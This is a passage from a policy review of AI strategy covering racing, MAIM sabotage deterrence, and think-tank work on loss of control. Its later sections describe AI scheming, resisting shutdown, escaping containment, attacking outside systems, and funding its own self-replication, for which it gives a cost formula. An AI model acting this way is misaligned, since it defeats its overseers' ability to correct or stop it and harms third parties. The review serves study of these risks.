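However, the more decisive each month of lead is, the larger m becomes and the less of its lead the leader can give up, so the reason for building a lead is also a reason to keep all of it. The leader would also have to know how far behind its rival was and be willing to stop. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that no AI company had shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, writes in the RAND and Perry World House collection that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies in 2025 that let them relax safeguards if competitors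 did. He also found that outside testers had only days or weeks with a new model by then, down from months in some cases.

The United States may also have too small a lead to give any of it up. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) reports that the analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney judged in 2025 that the United States and China were probably only months apart. That gap is closer to Aschenbrenner's bad case than to the two-year lead he hoped for.

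Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that arms control held in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads and would have gained little by cheating, whereas a state that secretly broke an AI treaty might gain a decisive advantage. He would offer China a deal only once America was clearly winning, promising to share the benefits and not to interfere in China's affairs. But a rival that expects to lose has the strongest reason to attack just before America reaches that point, and Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous".

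### What has happened to his forecasts

Kannegieter (2024) argued in Lawfare that the forecast of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The forecast has held up better than many readers expected. Automated AI research, on which the rest of the argument depends, has begun, and by August 2026 Anthropic's AI led about a quarter of the company's research and development. The forecast date for AGI is still a year away, and *Summary of Situational Awareness* puts superintelligence about a year after AGI.

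Aschenbrenner also expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. So far the US government has used export controls, early access to models and contract terms, while private companies still build the systems. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach assesses the forecasts separately from the politics. This is sensible, because fast progress would not show that a lead is decisive or that the leader would use it to improve safety.

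The evidence on automating alignment research is mixed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI systems propose training methods and data to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the failures and largely preserved the models' general abilities. But public benchmarks already measured these failures, and Aschenbrenner's plan has to work on behaviour that people can no longer judge. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (2026) concludes that automation will probably speed up research on capabilities, including dangerous ones, much more than research on alignment. In that case, a lead would improve safety less than Aschenbrenner hoped.

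### Superintelligence Strategy and MAIM

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They accept much of Aschenbrenner's forecast but think a state that tries to win the AI race outright will provoke an attack.

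"Superintelligence Strategy" describes three dangers: a rival with superintelligence could dominate everyone else, terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons or attack power and water systems, and a state could lose control of its own AI. Deterrence is meant to address the first and third. Against terrorists, the paper proposes nonproliferation, which includes tracking advanced chips and guarding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also recommends that states stay competitive, for example by making more chips at home.

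The deterrence regime is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). The argument for it has four steps:

1. A state that fully automates AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion", might leap far ahead of everyone else.
2. Other states cannot trust its promises, so they will see the project as a threat to their survival.
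3. They can sabotage it, because advanced AI depends on huge data centres, fragile chip supplies and companies with weak security.
4. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to start.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage already exists, and they want to make it more orderly. They propose an escalation ladder in which each step gives the other side a chance to stop. It starts with spying and covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, then moves to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, at the top, threats against targets unrelated to AI.

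The regime works only if states can detect a dangerous project in time and damage it. They also have to explain in advance what would provoke them, and they should build data centres far from cities so that a strike kills fewer people. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that security must be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for a rival government to watch the project and sabotage it. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), leaders on both sides also have to believe that pressing ahead carries a serious risk of sabotage or war.

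### Two fears behind one threat

A rival's project could threaten other states whether or not its makers keep control. If they do, they can dominate everyone else, and if they don't, the system itself may be the threat. Suppose the makers would keep control with probability k. Domination would do harm D to a watching state, and loss of control would do harm X. If sabotage lowers the project's chance of success by r and costs C, including the risk of war, then it is worthwhile when

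r × [kD + (1 − k)X] > C

If D and X are both enormous, the value of k hardly matters. Officials who trust alignment and officials who think it hopeless can therefore support the same threat, which is MAIM's main attraction as policy. MAIM works under both the tool model and the agent model. But if only one of the two fears is real, the right policy depends on which one it is.

| | Makers would keep control | Makers would lose control |
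|---|---|---|
| Whom does a finished project harm? | The builder's rivals | Everyone, including the builder |
| What do the builder's allies want? | They may welcome it | They want it stopped too |
| Does it help a rival to steal the model? | Yes, it restores the balance | No, it creates a second system that could escape |
| What would a saboteur do with the time gained? | Probably finish its own project | Work on safety, or on an agreement to stop |

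Two states that advance at the same pace and watch each other closely are fairly safe if the only real danger is that one will use AI to dominate the other. If loss of control is a real danger, both could stay level and still lose control of their systems. A threat aimed at a *unilateral* bid for power would not prevent that.

If loss of control is the only real risk, a country gains no advantage by building the system. Good evidence that nobody can control it should then persuade that country's leaders to stop without any threat from abroad. Deterrence would still be useful against leaders who refused to believe the evidence. Aschenbrenner's optimism about alignment shows how that could happen, since a capable government might think that only its rivals were reckless.

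### Objections to MAIM and the replies

Critics of MAIM doubt that states can monitor their rivals' AI development well enough. Algorithmic improvements, unlike missile silos, do not show up in satellite photographs. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that rivals will struggle to observe each other's progress as closely as MAIM requires. *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, questions whether a great power would recognise the last threshold before superintelligence.

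Hendrycks and Khoja, replying to critics in September 2025, say this problem arises in any race for superintelligence, because states that can't see each other's projects will assume the worst whether or not anyone has named a deterrence regime. They want inspections and other ways to verify what data centres do, and expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this circular, because a state needs to be able to see a violation before it can credibly threaten to punish one. The only way around this would be to threaten the rival's other assets until it allowed inspections, which looks a lot like blackmail.

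Hendrycks and Khoja are right that secrecy is dangerous even without MAIM. But a government with a sabotage plan ready may act on weak intelligence that it would otherwise have ignored. Their answer also does little to prevent mistakes before inspections begin, when they are most likely.

Critics worry at least as much about the risk of escalation. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive" and that a state might attack too early. They also doubt that the threat would deter anyone, since a state that gives up its programme loses as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. A threatened state might as well continue and hope the attack fails.

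Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that sabotage is self-defence. They also say MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop a project. A threatened state would have to spend money on protection, might choose less risky methods, and would reveal its intentions if it refused to negotiate. Rivals could then consider "sober next steps", which Hendrycks and Khoja do not define. This reply concedes that sabotage alone may not deter a determined state. The threat then depends on the upper part of the escalation ladder, where war is most likely.

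MIRI makes the related objection that sabotage would mostly cause delay. Developers who discover a corrupted training run can return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Delay can still prevent one state from dominating others. If a state leads by four months and sabotage sets it back six, it loses its lead, at least while the saboteur's own project keeps moving. But delay only postpones a loss of control over AI, unless somebody uses the time to make the systems safer.

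*Against racing to AGI* gives a more balanced view of escalation. It accepts that deterrence makes conflict more likely but points out that an unrestrained race does too, and that deterrence could allow more time for technical safety work. It also identifies a risk that other critics miss. States in a standoff would want AI systems that strongly favour their own side and police their rivals, and building systems this way could make the systems more inclined to seek power. Deterrence, which is meant partly to prevent loss of control, might therefore make it more likely.

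The last major dispute is about the red line. Three of MIRI's seven conditions for deterrence concern it: nobody can take the forbidden action without crossing the line, others can monitor it, and both sides know where it is. Hendrycks proposes fully automated AI research as one such line. MIRI replies that developers could approach that line in steps too small to justify an attack. It adds that a recursion might happen too fast for anyone to detect it and respond.

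Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give it months or years. They also say deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be. States could begin with a vague threat and clarify it in talks.

AI leads a growing share of Anthropic's research, which suggests that MIRI has the stronger argument. Automation seems gradual, with no obvious point that justifies bombing a data centre. Ambiguity works better for deterring attacks on a power grid, because blackouts are obvious. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. These are easier to see, but states would have to give up many benefits of AI that Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep.

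Comparisons between MAIM and nuclear deterrence have caused some confusion. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that MAD has a clear red line because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. He and Delaney also question whether a state could identify who had sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM depends on preventing a project, not on retaliating, so sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. But they also want to use early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. If engineers mistake covert sabotage for an ordinary software fault, they will fix it and carry on, and their government will never get the warning.

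### Whether the run-up or the arrival is more dangerous

Aschenbrenner and MAIM's supporters both expect the danger to be greatest around the time one state pulls ahead. Contributors to the RAND and Perry World House collection disagree about this. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the long approach to AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, because governments misjudge each other when they are unsure what their rivals have built and how those rivals would react to pressure. She compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

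Kreps therefore argues for reaching AGI faster, provided that states can track each other's progress through published test results and how much computing power they use. AGI could then help governments forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. Kreps treats AGI as a forecasting tool that sometimes makes errors, which is the faulty-tool model. The remedy is to test it and agree on what to do when it fails.

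Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners. He describes four possible crises: automated forces could escalate a clash before people understood it, a state could strike first to stop a rival's AI, a small group could use AI for a biological attack or cyberattack, or people could lose control of an advanced system. Only the last requires modeling AI as an agent. Brundage explains that AI systems increasingly know what people want, but making sure they *care* about it is harder.

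Much of this disagreement comes from different timetables. Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, so shortening the wait could remove decades of uncertainty. Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is closer to right, the uncertain period is already short and hurrying would gain little. The case for speed also assumes that states are open about their progress, but a race tends to destroy that openness. Kreps acknowledges that a state that hides its progress could gain an advantage over one that reveals it.

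Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe. Even if Fearon is right that AGI could never disarm a nuclear power, a government that believed otherwise might attack a rival's data centres. Mueller suggests protecting those sites, threatening retaliation or reassuring the potential attacker. For some states, convincing evidence that superintelligence would not make anyone all-powerful could prevent more wars than a stronger threat would.

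Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that ordinary arms control can reassure states, because civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to see a country's economic and military secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example through special hardware or watermarks. This would help a state judge what AI its rival's military has, but not whether the rival could control a civilian research system, where recursive self-improvement would probably begin.

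### Resilience as an alternative to racing or sabotage

RAND researchers have since looked for ways to make losing the race less frightening. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) compares the competition to a marathon. The winner is the country that benefits most from AI after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, so managing risk becomes a way to compete. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems. This is a thorough version of the faulty-tool model, and it works as long as the country survives each accident.

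*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the Cold War, when the superpowers made their rivalry more stable. It proposes making America's AI industry and infrastructure resilient, which would deter attacks without holding back the country's technology. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, whose supporters want AI projects to remain vulnerable.

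The choice between resilient and vulnerable data centres depends heavily on whether AI is modelled as a tool or an agent. If superintelligence obeys its owners, resilient data centres reduce the temptation to strike first, much as missile submarines did. If it might not obey, resilience has a drawback that the nuclear comparison doesn't cover, because a network built to keep running through an enemy attack could also be harder for its own operators to shut down.

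## Think-tank papers that treat AI as a possible adversary

Several papers written for national security officials plan for the possibility that an AI becomes its owner's opponent. In that case, a data centre that no enemy can shut down would become a danger to its owner. The papers describe advanced AI as a new kind of adversary and adapt methods that armed forces and intelligence agencies developed for human ones. Some also call for the government to build and use much more AI, and they don't always explain how the two aims fit together.

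### The Gladstone report of 2024

In November 2022 the US State Department awarded Gladstone AI, a small company that taught officials about the technology, a $250,000 contract to study the dangers of advanced AI. Jeremie Harris, Edouard Harris and Mark Beall spoke to more than 200 people and published an action plan in March 2024. Their main concerns were weaponised AI and loss of control, which at worst could become an "extinction-level threat to the human species".

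The plan called for Congress to make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. A new federal agency would set the limit, perhaps just above what the best models of the time had used, and developers would need its permission to train and release models above a lower threshold. The plan also asked officials to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with prison as a possible penalty. Few government-funded documents have taken the agent model as far as recommending that AI be limited or not built.

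The report carried a notice that it did not reflect the government's views, and almost none of its recommendations were adopted. Congress did not create the proposed agency or limit computing power. The 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged developers to publish model weights, which Gladstone had wanted to restrict. The government did hold back some models in June 2026, but it used export controls to do so.

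Beall's own emphasis also changed. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a later talk by Beall, proposed export controls and deterrence, faster military adoption of AI, and diplomacy with China. Beall described this as combining "acceleration and altruism", which is very different from a legal limit on training.

### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a paper on AGI and national security in February 2025, and Mitre summarised it for a Senate subcommittee that March. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if an AI company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent. He thought AGI's arrival was uncertain but plausible enough to plan for.

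The table gives his five problems. The remedies and side effects are inferences from his account, not his own list.

| Problem | What could happen | Obvious remedy | What the remedy could make worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | One state suddenly gains a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that also disables the victim's means of striking back | Find the weapon first | Instability, because rivals see a bid for dominance |
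| Systemic shifts | The balance of power moves towards states that adopt AGI well | Adopt it throughout the armed forces | Artificial entities, because there are more systems to lose control of |
| Empowered nonexperts | AGI acts as a "malicious mentor" to people who want to make dangerous weapons | Restrict access and keep methods secret | Instability, because rivals can't tell what is being built |
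| Artificial entities | AGI acts on its own and resists control | Contain it, or delay | Wonder weapons, because a less careful rival may get one first |
| Instability | Rivals misjudge each other and start a war | Be open with them | Empowered nonexperts, because published details help them too |

Under "artificial entities", Mitre imagines an AGI with enough autonomy and agency "to be considered an independent actor on the global stage". His example is a system with advanced programming skills that escapes the computers meant to contain it and acts across the internet. It could be misaligned and so do harm that nobody intended. In the extreme case, its objective gives it a reason to resist being turned off, the same incentive as in the first section's shutdown calculation.

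An AI system is an adversary in Mitre's sense only if it is both independent and misaligned. A misaligned system that stays inside its developer's computers has a serious fault, but engineers can still study it. A well-aligned system that escaped would pose an unusual legal problem but might be harmless. Mitre cited no experiments on either condition to senators, only 2023 testimony by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, so the case was theoretical in early 2025.

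His problems conflict most sharply over hacking. Skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer networks would make AGI a wonder weapon, but it would also let an AGI escape. A government that seeks the weapon therefore has to develop the ability it most needs to contain.

In a video released with the testimony, Mitre recommends that national security agencies look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" by giving operators access to advanced AI with ample computing power and suitable networks. He also recommends contingency plans for a loss of control, which RAND has since rehearsed in its exercises. Doing both is defensible, because officials who experiment with a system may notice early that it is hard to control. But an escaping system could also use the computing power and network connections, and Mitre does not say how the experimenters should limit them or what result should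 make them stop.

In June 2025 he stressed that progress on one problem could make another worse, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk with the same title. The paper helps officials see this trade-off but gives them no way to decide how much of one danger to accept to reduce another.

Mitre also suggested judging the next National Defense Strategy against the five problems. The strategy's public text, released in January 2026, addresses none of them.

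### Warning signs for loss of control

Intelligence agencies use a method called indications and warning to avoid surprise attacks. Analysts decide beforehand which events would suggest an attack is coming, such as troops moving towards a border, and watch for them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) apply the method to AI itself in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, and Steven Kelly was previously an FBI agent and a senior official on the National Security Council staff.

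They define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted results. The definition covers today's general-purpose models and the agents built on them, not AGI. It doesn't require the system to have a goal of its own, so a bad enough malfunction would count.

Their explanation of the mechanism does involve goals. Training can produce a network that runs its own internal search for good answers, with an objective that differs from the one its developers set. Developers may not notice, because a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons. An unwanted goal may then survive attempts to correct it. They also distinguish losing control *of* an AI system, when it gets around its safeguards, from losing control *to* one,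 when people gradually hand over decisions. They illustrate the second with the Soviet Union, where citizens ceded control to a political system that came to exist mainly to preserve itself.

The framework has seven indicators:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned
- manipulating vulnerable users or operators
- deceiving people
- acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement
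- acquiring resources without authorisation
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations
- drifting out of alignment during use

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call a behaviour on this list an "indicator" and a documented case of it an "indication". They report indications of all seven, in experiments and in deployed products, but acknowledge that there is no hard evidence yet that AI can cause a full loss of control. Both statements can be true because these behaviours can occur without leading to a full loss of control.

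How much a warning sign should worry anyone depends on how often it turns up when nothing is wrong. The report says that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst case should make the risk a national priority, so suppose an analyst starts from 5 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 19. On seeing an indicator, the analyst should multiply the odds by

P(indicator, if loss of control is coming) ÷ P(indicator, if it is not)

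If the sign is twice as likely before a real loss of control as otherwise, the probability rises to about 10 per cent. If it is ten times as likely, the probability rises to about 34 per cent. Machine learning systems often pursue the wrong goal in new situations, so that sign is probably closer to the first case, while sabotaging a shutdown is closer to the second. The framework doesn't include such weights, and nobody has a record of past losses of control from which to estimate them.

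It does have six warning levels:

- Level 0: nobody has observed any indicator.
- Level 1: indications appear only in research or controlled tests.
- Level 2: isolated incidents occur in deployed systems, or several studies find the same indicator.
- Level 3: many incidents in deployed systems show a consistent pattern.
- Level 4: incidents are widespread, three or more indicators appear in one case, systems conceal things strategically, and there is measurable harm.
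- Level 5: the means of control have failed, corrections don't work, and few ways of containing the harm remain.

The scale is useful because it lets officials agree on responses before a crisis. For now it gives them clearer guidance on when to be alarmed than on what to do, since Tkeshelashvili and colleagues left specific countermeasures to later publications. It also works only if control is lost gradually, as they expect. A system that schemed successfully would produce no indications, so a long period at Level 1 could mean that AI is safe or that the signs are well hidden.

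The term "loss of control" also appears in a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Under the bill, the Department of Energy might have to evaluate loss of control as a type of AI incident. The bill's definition includes cases where a system subverts oversight or shutdown, a possibility the Pentagon's rules on weapons never mention.

### Rogue AI and the limits of deterrence

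The most direct description of AI as an adversary is in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. The paper says that a powerful AI outside human control could become "a novel class of threat actor". Defence planners have always assumed that threats come from people, in governments or armed groups. A rogue AI would combine human or superhuman thinking with the speed and scale of software, and might have motives that deterrence could not influence.

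Generous and colleagues cite separate findings that large models could deceive their overseers, could outdo people at personalised persuasion, and had some of the skills needed to copy themselves to other computers. The danger would come from one system with all three abilities at a much higher level. They concede that an uncontrollable AI may be unlikely in the near term, and in November 2025 nobody had shown a system with this combination.

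These papers argue that deterrence would probably fail against an AI adversary. Deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive a threat, weigh the consequences and change its behaviour. The papers argue that a self-preserving AI probably wouldn't share those incentives, and that sanctions and lawsuits would mean little to it. This goes a little too far, because a system that maximised a score could weigh the consequences of being destroyed as well as a human general could.

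They have a better reason in the system's ability to copy itself. Suppose n copies run in different places, and defenders can find and destroy each one with probability d. The chance of destroying them all is

dⁿ

If defenders have a 90 per cent chance of destroying a single copy, they have about a 12 per cent chance of destroying all of 20 copies, and about half of 1 per cent for 50. A threat of destruction has no deterrent effect if it will almost certainly fail. The calculation assumes that each copy's survival is independent of the others', and a weakness they all shared would greatly improve the defenders' chances. It still suggests that a government has to prevent copying or act very early, because it can't rely on retaliation afterwards.

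Generous and colleagues recommend preparations of that kind. They want trained teams and resources in place before an incident, as well as disciplined monitoring, including a powerful computer, cut off from all networks, where researchers could study rogue AI in realistic conditions. They also want more secrecy about the methods for catching a misbehaving system. Developers train AI on public writing that includes these methods, and Generous and colleagues compare this to giving an adversary the war plans. They don't discuss the drawback that secrecy would prevent outside researchers, who find many of the flaws in these methods, from checking them.

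Only a small part of their paper is about rogue AI. In most of it, they argue that American defence plans are too slow, since AI can now produce in a few years the scientific progress that planners expect to take decades. They propose an "AI Factory for Defense Science", where large numbers of agents running on a supercomputer would search for new weapons and weaknesses. This raises the conflict from RAND's list again, because the laboratory would be running one of the world's largest collections of agents with expert knowledge of weapons in order to learn what such agents can do. The isolated computer they propose for studying rogue AI would be a sensible place to start, but they don't connect the two proposals.

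Other writers have asked how a third party that can't be deterred would affect relations between states. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) revives the Cold War idea that a third party could provoke a war between two nuclear powers for its own benefit. Strategists used to imagine a smaller state or a terrorist group doing this, and Panda adds an AI that sustains itself. Two governments might each be well deterred by the other and still go to war over an attack that neither had ordered.

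### "Sovereign agents"

In late October 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, by Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers. *Sovereign Agents* distinguishes two kinds of agent that run outside human control. A persistent agent is still pursuing a fixed task that could end, while a sovereign agent pursues its own survival without limit and may change its aims along the way. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) describes the difference as one between agents that go rogue on a task and agents "that never stop".

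*Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI agent, lists the seven capabilities that make up the pathway. An agent reaches "minimal sovereignty" when it can keep itself running on some computer and revise its own directives. It reaches "expanded sovereignty" when it can also acquire resources, spread copies of itself, coordinate them, resist shutdown and improve itself. CNAS calls the result "proliferation with no kill switch".

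Simple economics shows how that could happen without any single dramatic escape. Suppose each copy earns r dollars a month, costs h to run, and needs s to start a new copy. It can then fund a new copy every

s ÷ (r − h) months

An agent that earned $3,000 a month, cost $2,000 a month to run and needed $2,000 to copy itself could make a copy every two months. To shrink the population, defenders would have to keep the average copy's life below two months for as long as any copies remained. If agents earned less than they cost to run, they would run out of money unless they stole it or somebody else paid. Whether agents can reliably earn more than they cost is therefore one of the most important facts about this threat, and it may change as models improve and computing gets cheaper.

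CNAS cites disclosures from the summer of 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests and attacked real systems. The UK's AI Security Institute reported comparable attacks. In CNAS's terms, these agents were persistent because each was pursuing a narrow task. Using different terms, Sourbut (2026) similarly concludes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI systems have already broken into computers and out of containment, but that a full escape remains hypothetical.

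These incidents also expose a weakness in the six warning levels, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues assumed that the effects of a test would stay within it. The incidents began in controlled tests, which suggests Level 1, but they harmed outside systems, which is one of the signs of Level 4.

According to Hermes, CNAS recommends that developers name sovereign agents as a risk in their safety frameworks, test for them, and work with government agencies on isolated test sites and kill switches. It also recommends that lawmakers require transparency and incident reports, and that Congress make anyone who releases a sovereign agent liable for the harm it does.

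CNAS also proposes a public-private body modelled on the Conficker Working Group, in which Microsoft, internet companies and security researchers fought a computer worm in 2009. The group succeeded mostly by blocking the internet addresses from which the worm was supposed to collect its instructions. The precedent is not very encouraging, because millions of computers stayed infected for years and a sovereign agent would not need instructions from anyone.

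Liability makes most sense if people release these agents on purpose, and some might. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), an academic paper on the same idea, suggests that somebody could launch one for profit or as an open-ended experiment, and that it could keep running after its operator lost interest. In *Sovereign Agents* (2026), Hu and Rong trace the agents' independence to the decentralised networks they run on, which are designed so that nobody can override a program. In these cases an operator makes the decisive choice, as in the tool model, but the harm then outlasts any operator's control. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* treats the arrival of such agents as inevitable and doubts that any regulation can prevent it. It suggests that people may need more open-weight models to defend themselves, which is nearly the opposite of Gladstone's advice.

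CNAS's *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026), a March submission to the government's AI standards centre, had described agents differently, as useful software "poised to transform American productivity", and had treated whether people can trust it as the main problem. The two papers are compatible, since a government can promote a technology and prepare for its worst failure. But an official who read only the March paper would learn the faulty-tool model.

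### The case that institutions set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reject much of the outlook behind these papers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed at which its effects arrive will depend more on change in people and organisations than on AI's capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and on open-ended ones. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence.

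They advise reforming institutions and building society's resilience, which they call the most neglected defence. Kapoor and Narayanan had made a related argument about control in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they called catastrophic misalignment the most speculative risk they considered. They expected organisations to give a system important powers only after it had worked reliably in less important roles. They would put the main defences outside the model, in the networks and institutions it might attack.

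Other critics see ordinary failures in the incidents CNAS examines. Mehta (2026), in *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, blames poor security at the leading AI companies and weak regulation for the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it humanises the agents, makes good headlines and hides the real issues. That warning about language is fair, but it doesn't settle what the agents were doing, because a program can persistently pursue an unintended goal whatever it is called. Poor security also explains how an agent got out better than it explains why the agent went on to attack somebody.

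Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, points out that AI companies still have considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which others examine them. Much of the evidence in the CNAS paper comes from those companies' disclosures. They may have reasons to make their products sound formidable, but admitting that their agents attacked strangers' computers also damages their reputations.

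Some of the sceptical evidence predates the summer's incidents. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026), published in April, found that many real uses of agents were still experimental and that their effectiveness was rather limited. A CNAS commentary (2025) urged humility because nobody knew whether AGI was possible. A sovereign agent would need to pay its bills and avoid removal, but it would not need to be an AGI.

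The best reply to Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan is that institutions slow down only the uses of AI that need their cooperation. A hospital has to change its routines before AI can improve care, and an army has to retrain its officers. An agent outside human control needs computing power, money and access, but it could get all of them without anyone's approval. The "chasm" that Kapoor and colleagues describe between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones adds to the worry, because breaking into a computer and starting a new copy both have checkable results. Winning a long political contest against human governments is much more open-ended, which is a reason to doubt the most extreme scenarios but not the middle of CNAS's pathway.

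Institutions can also choose to remove the delays this argument relies on. Hegseth's January memo sets a 30-day deadline for new models, which does not fit the gradual extension of trust that Kapoor and Narayanan expected. And a system can earn trust in minor roles without deserving it, if it behaves differently when it detects signs of a test.

The two camps are closer on policy than on forecasts. Incident reports, isolated test sites and well-defended networks would help against criminals and faulty software as well as against a sovereign agent, so a government needn't decide which camp is right before paying for them. The camps differ more over measures that are useful only if AI can become an adversary, such as standing teams to hunt an escaped system or secrecy about detection methods. CSIS's *Lost in Definition* identifies a practical obstacle to both camps' policies, which is that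 suppliers to national security agencies use "agentic" for anything from a simple script to a system that acts alone for long periods. As a result, testers can't set standards for agents, and officials who have bought one may not know which kind they have.

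## How possible loss of control changes the case for racing

A government that takes loss of control seriously still has to decide whether to race. Game theorists have tried to work out how large the danger must be before racing becomes the worse choice. Their answers depend mainly on how bad a rival's victory would be and whether holding back would make anyone safer.

### Trading safety for speed

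*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

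A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions, so when μ is large, a team gains little by skipping them.

The disaster could come from a malfunction or from a system with its own goals, so the set-up fits both the faulty-tool model and the agent model. Under the tool model, precautions would have no benefit and every team would drop them.

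Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

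s = μ/(en)

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks, while strong ones can be careful. If every team knows every capability, only Δ, the best team's lead over the second best, matters. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to accept a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. That risk isn't worth taking while the leader's safety level is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e. In all three cases, the safety level cannot exceed 1.

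| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Risk of disaster, low μ | Risk of disaster, high μ | High μ starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) | 0 | en |
| Their own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) | en − e + 1 |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) | e |

With μ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

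| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

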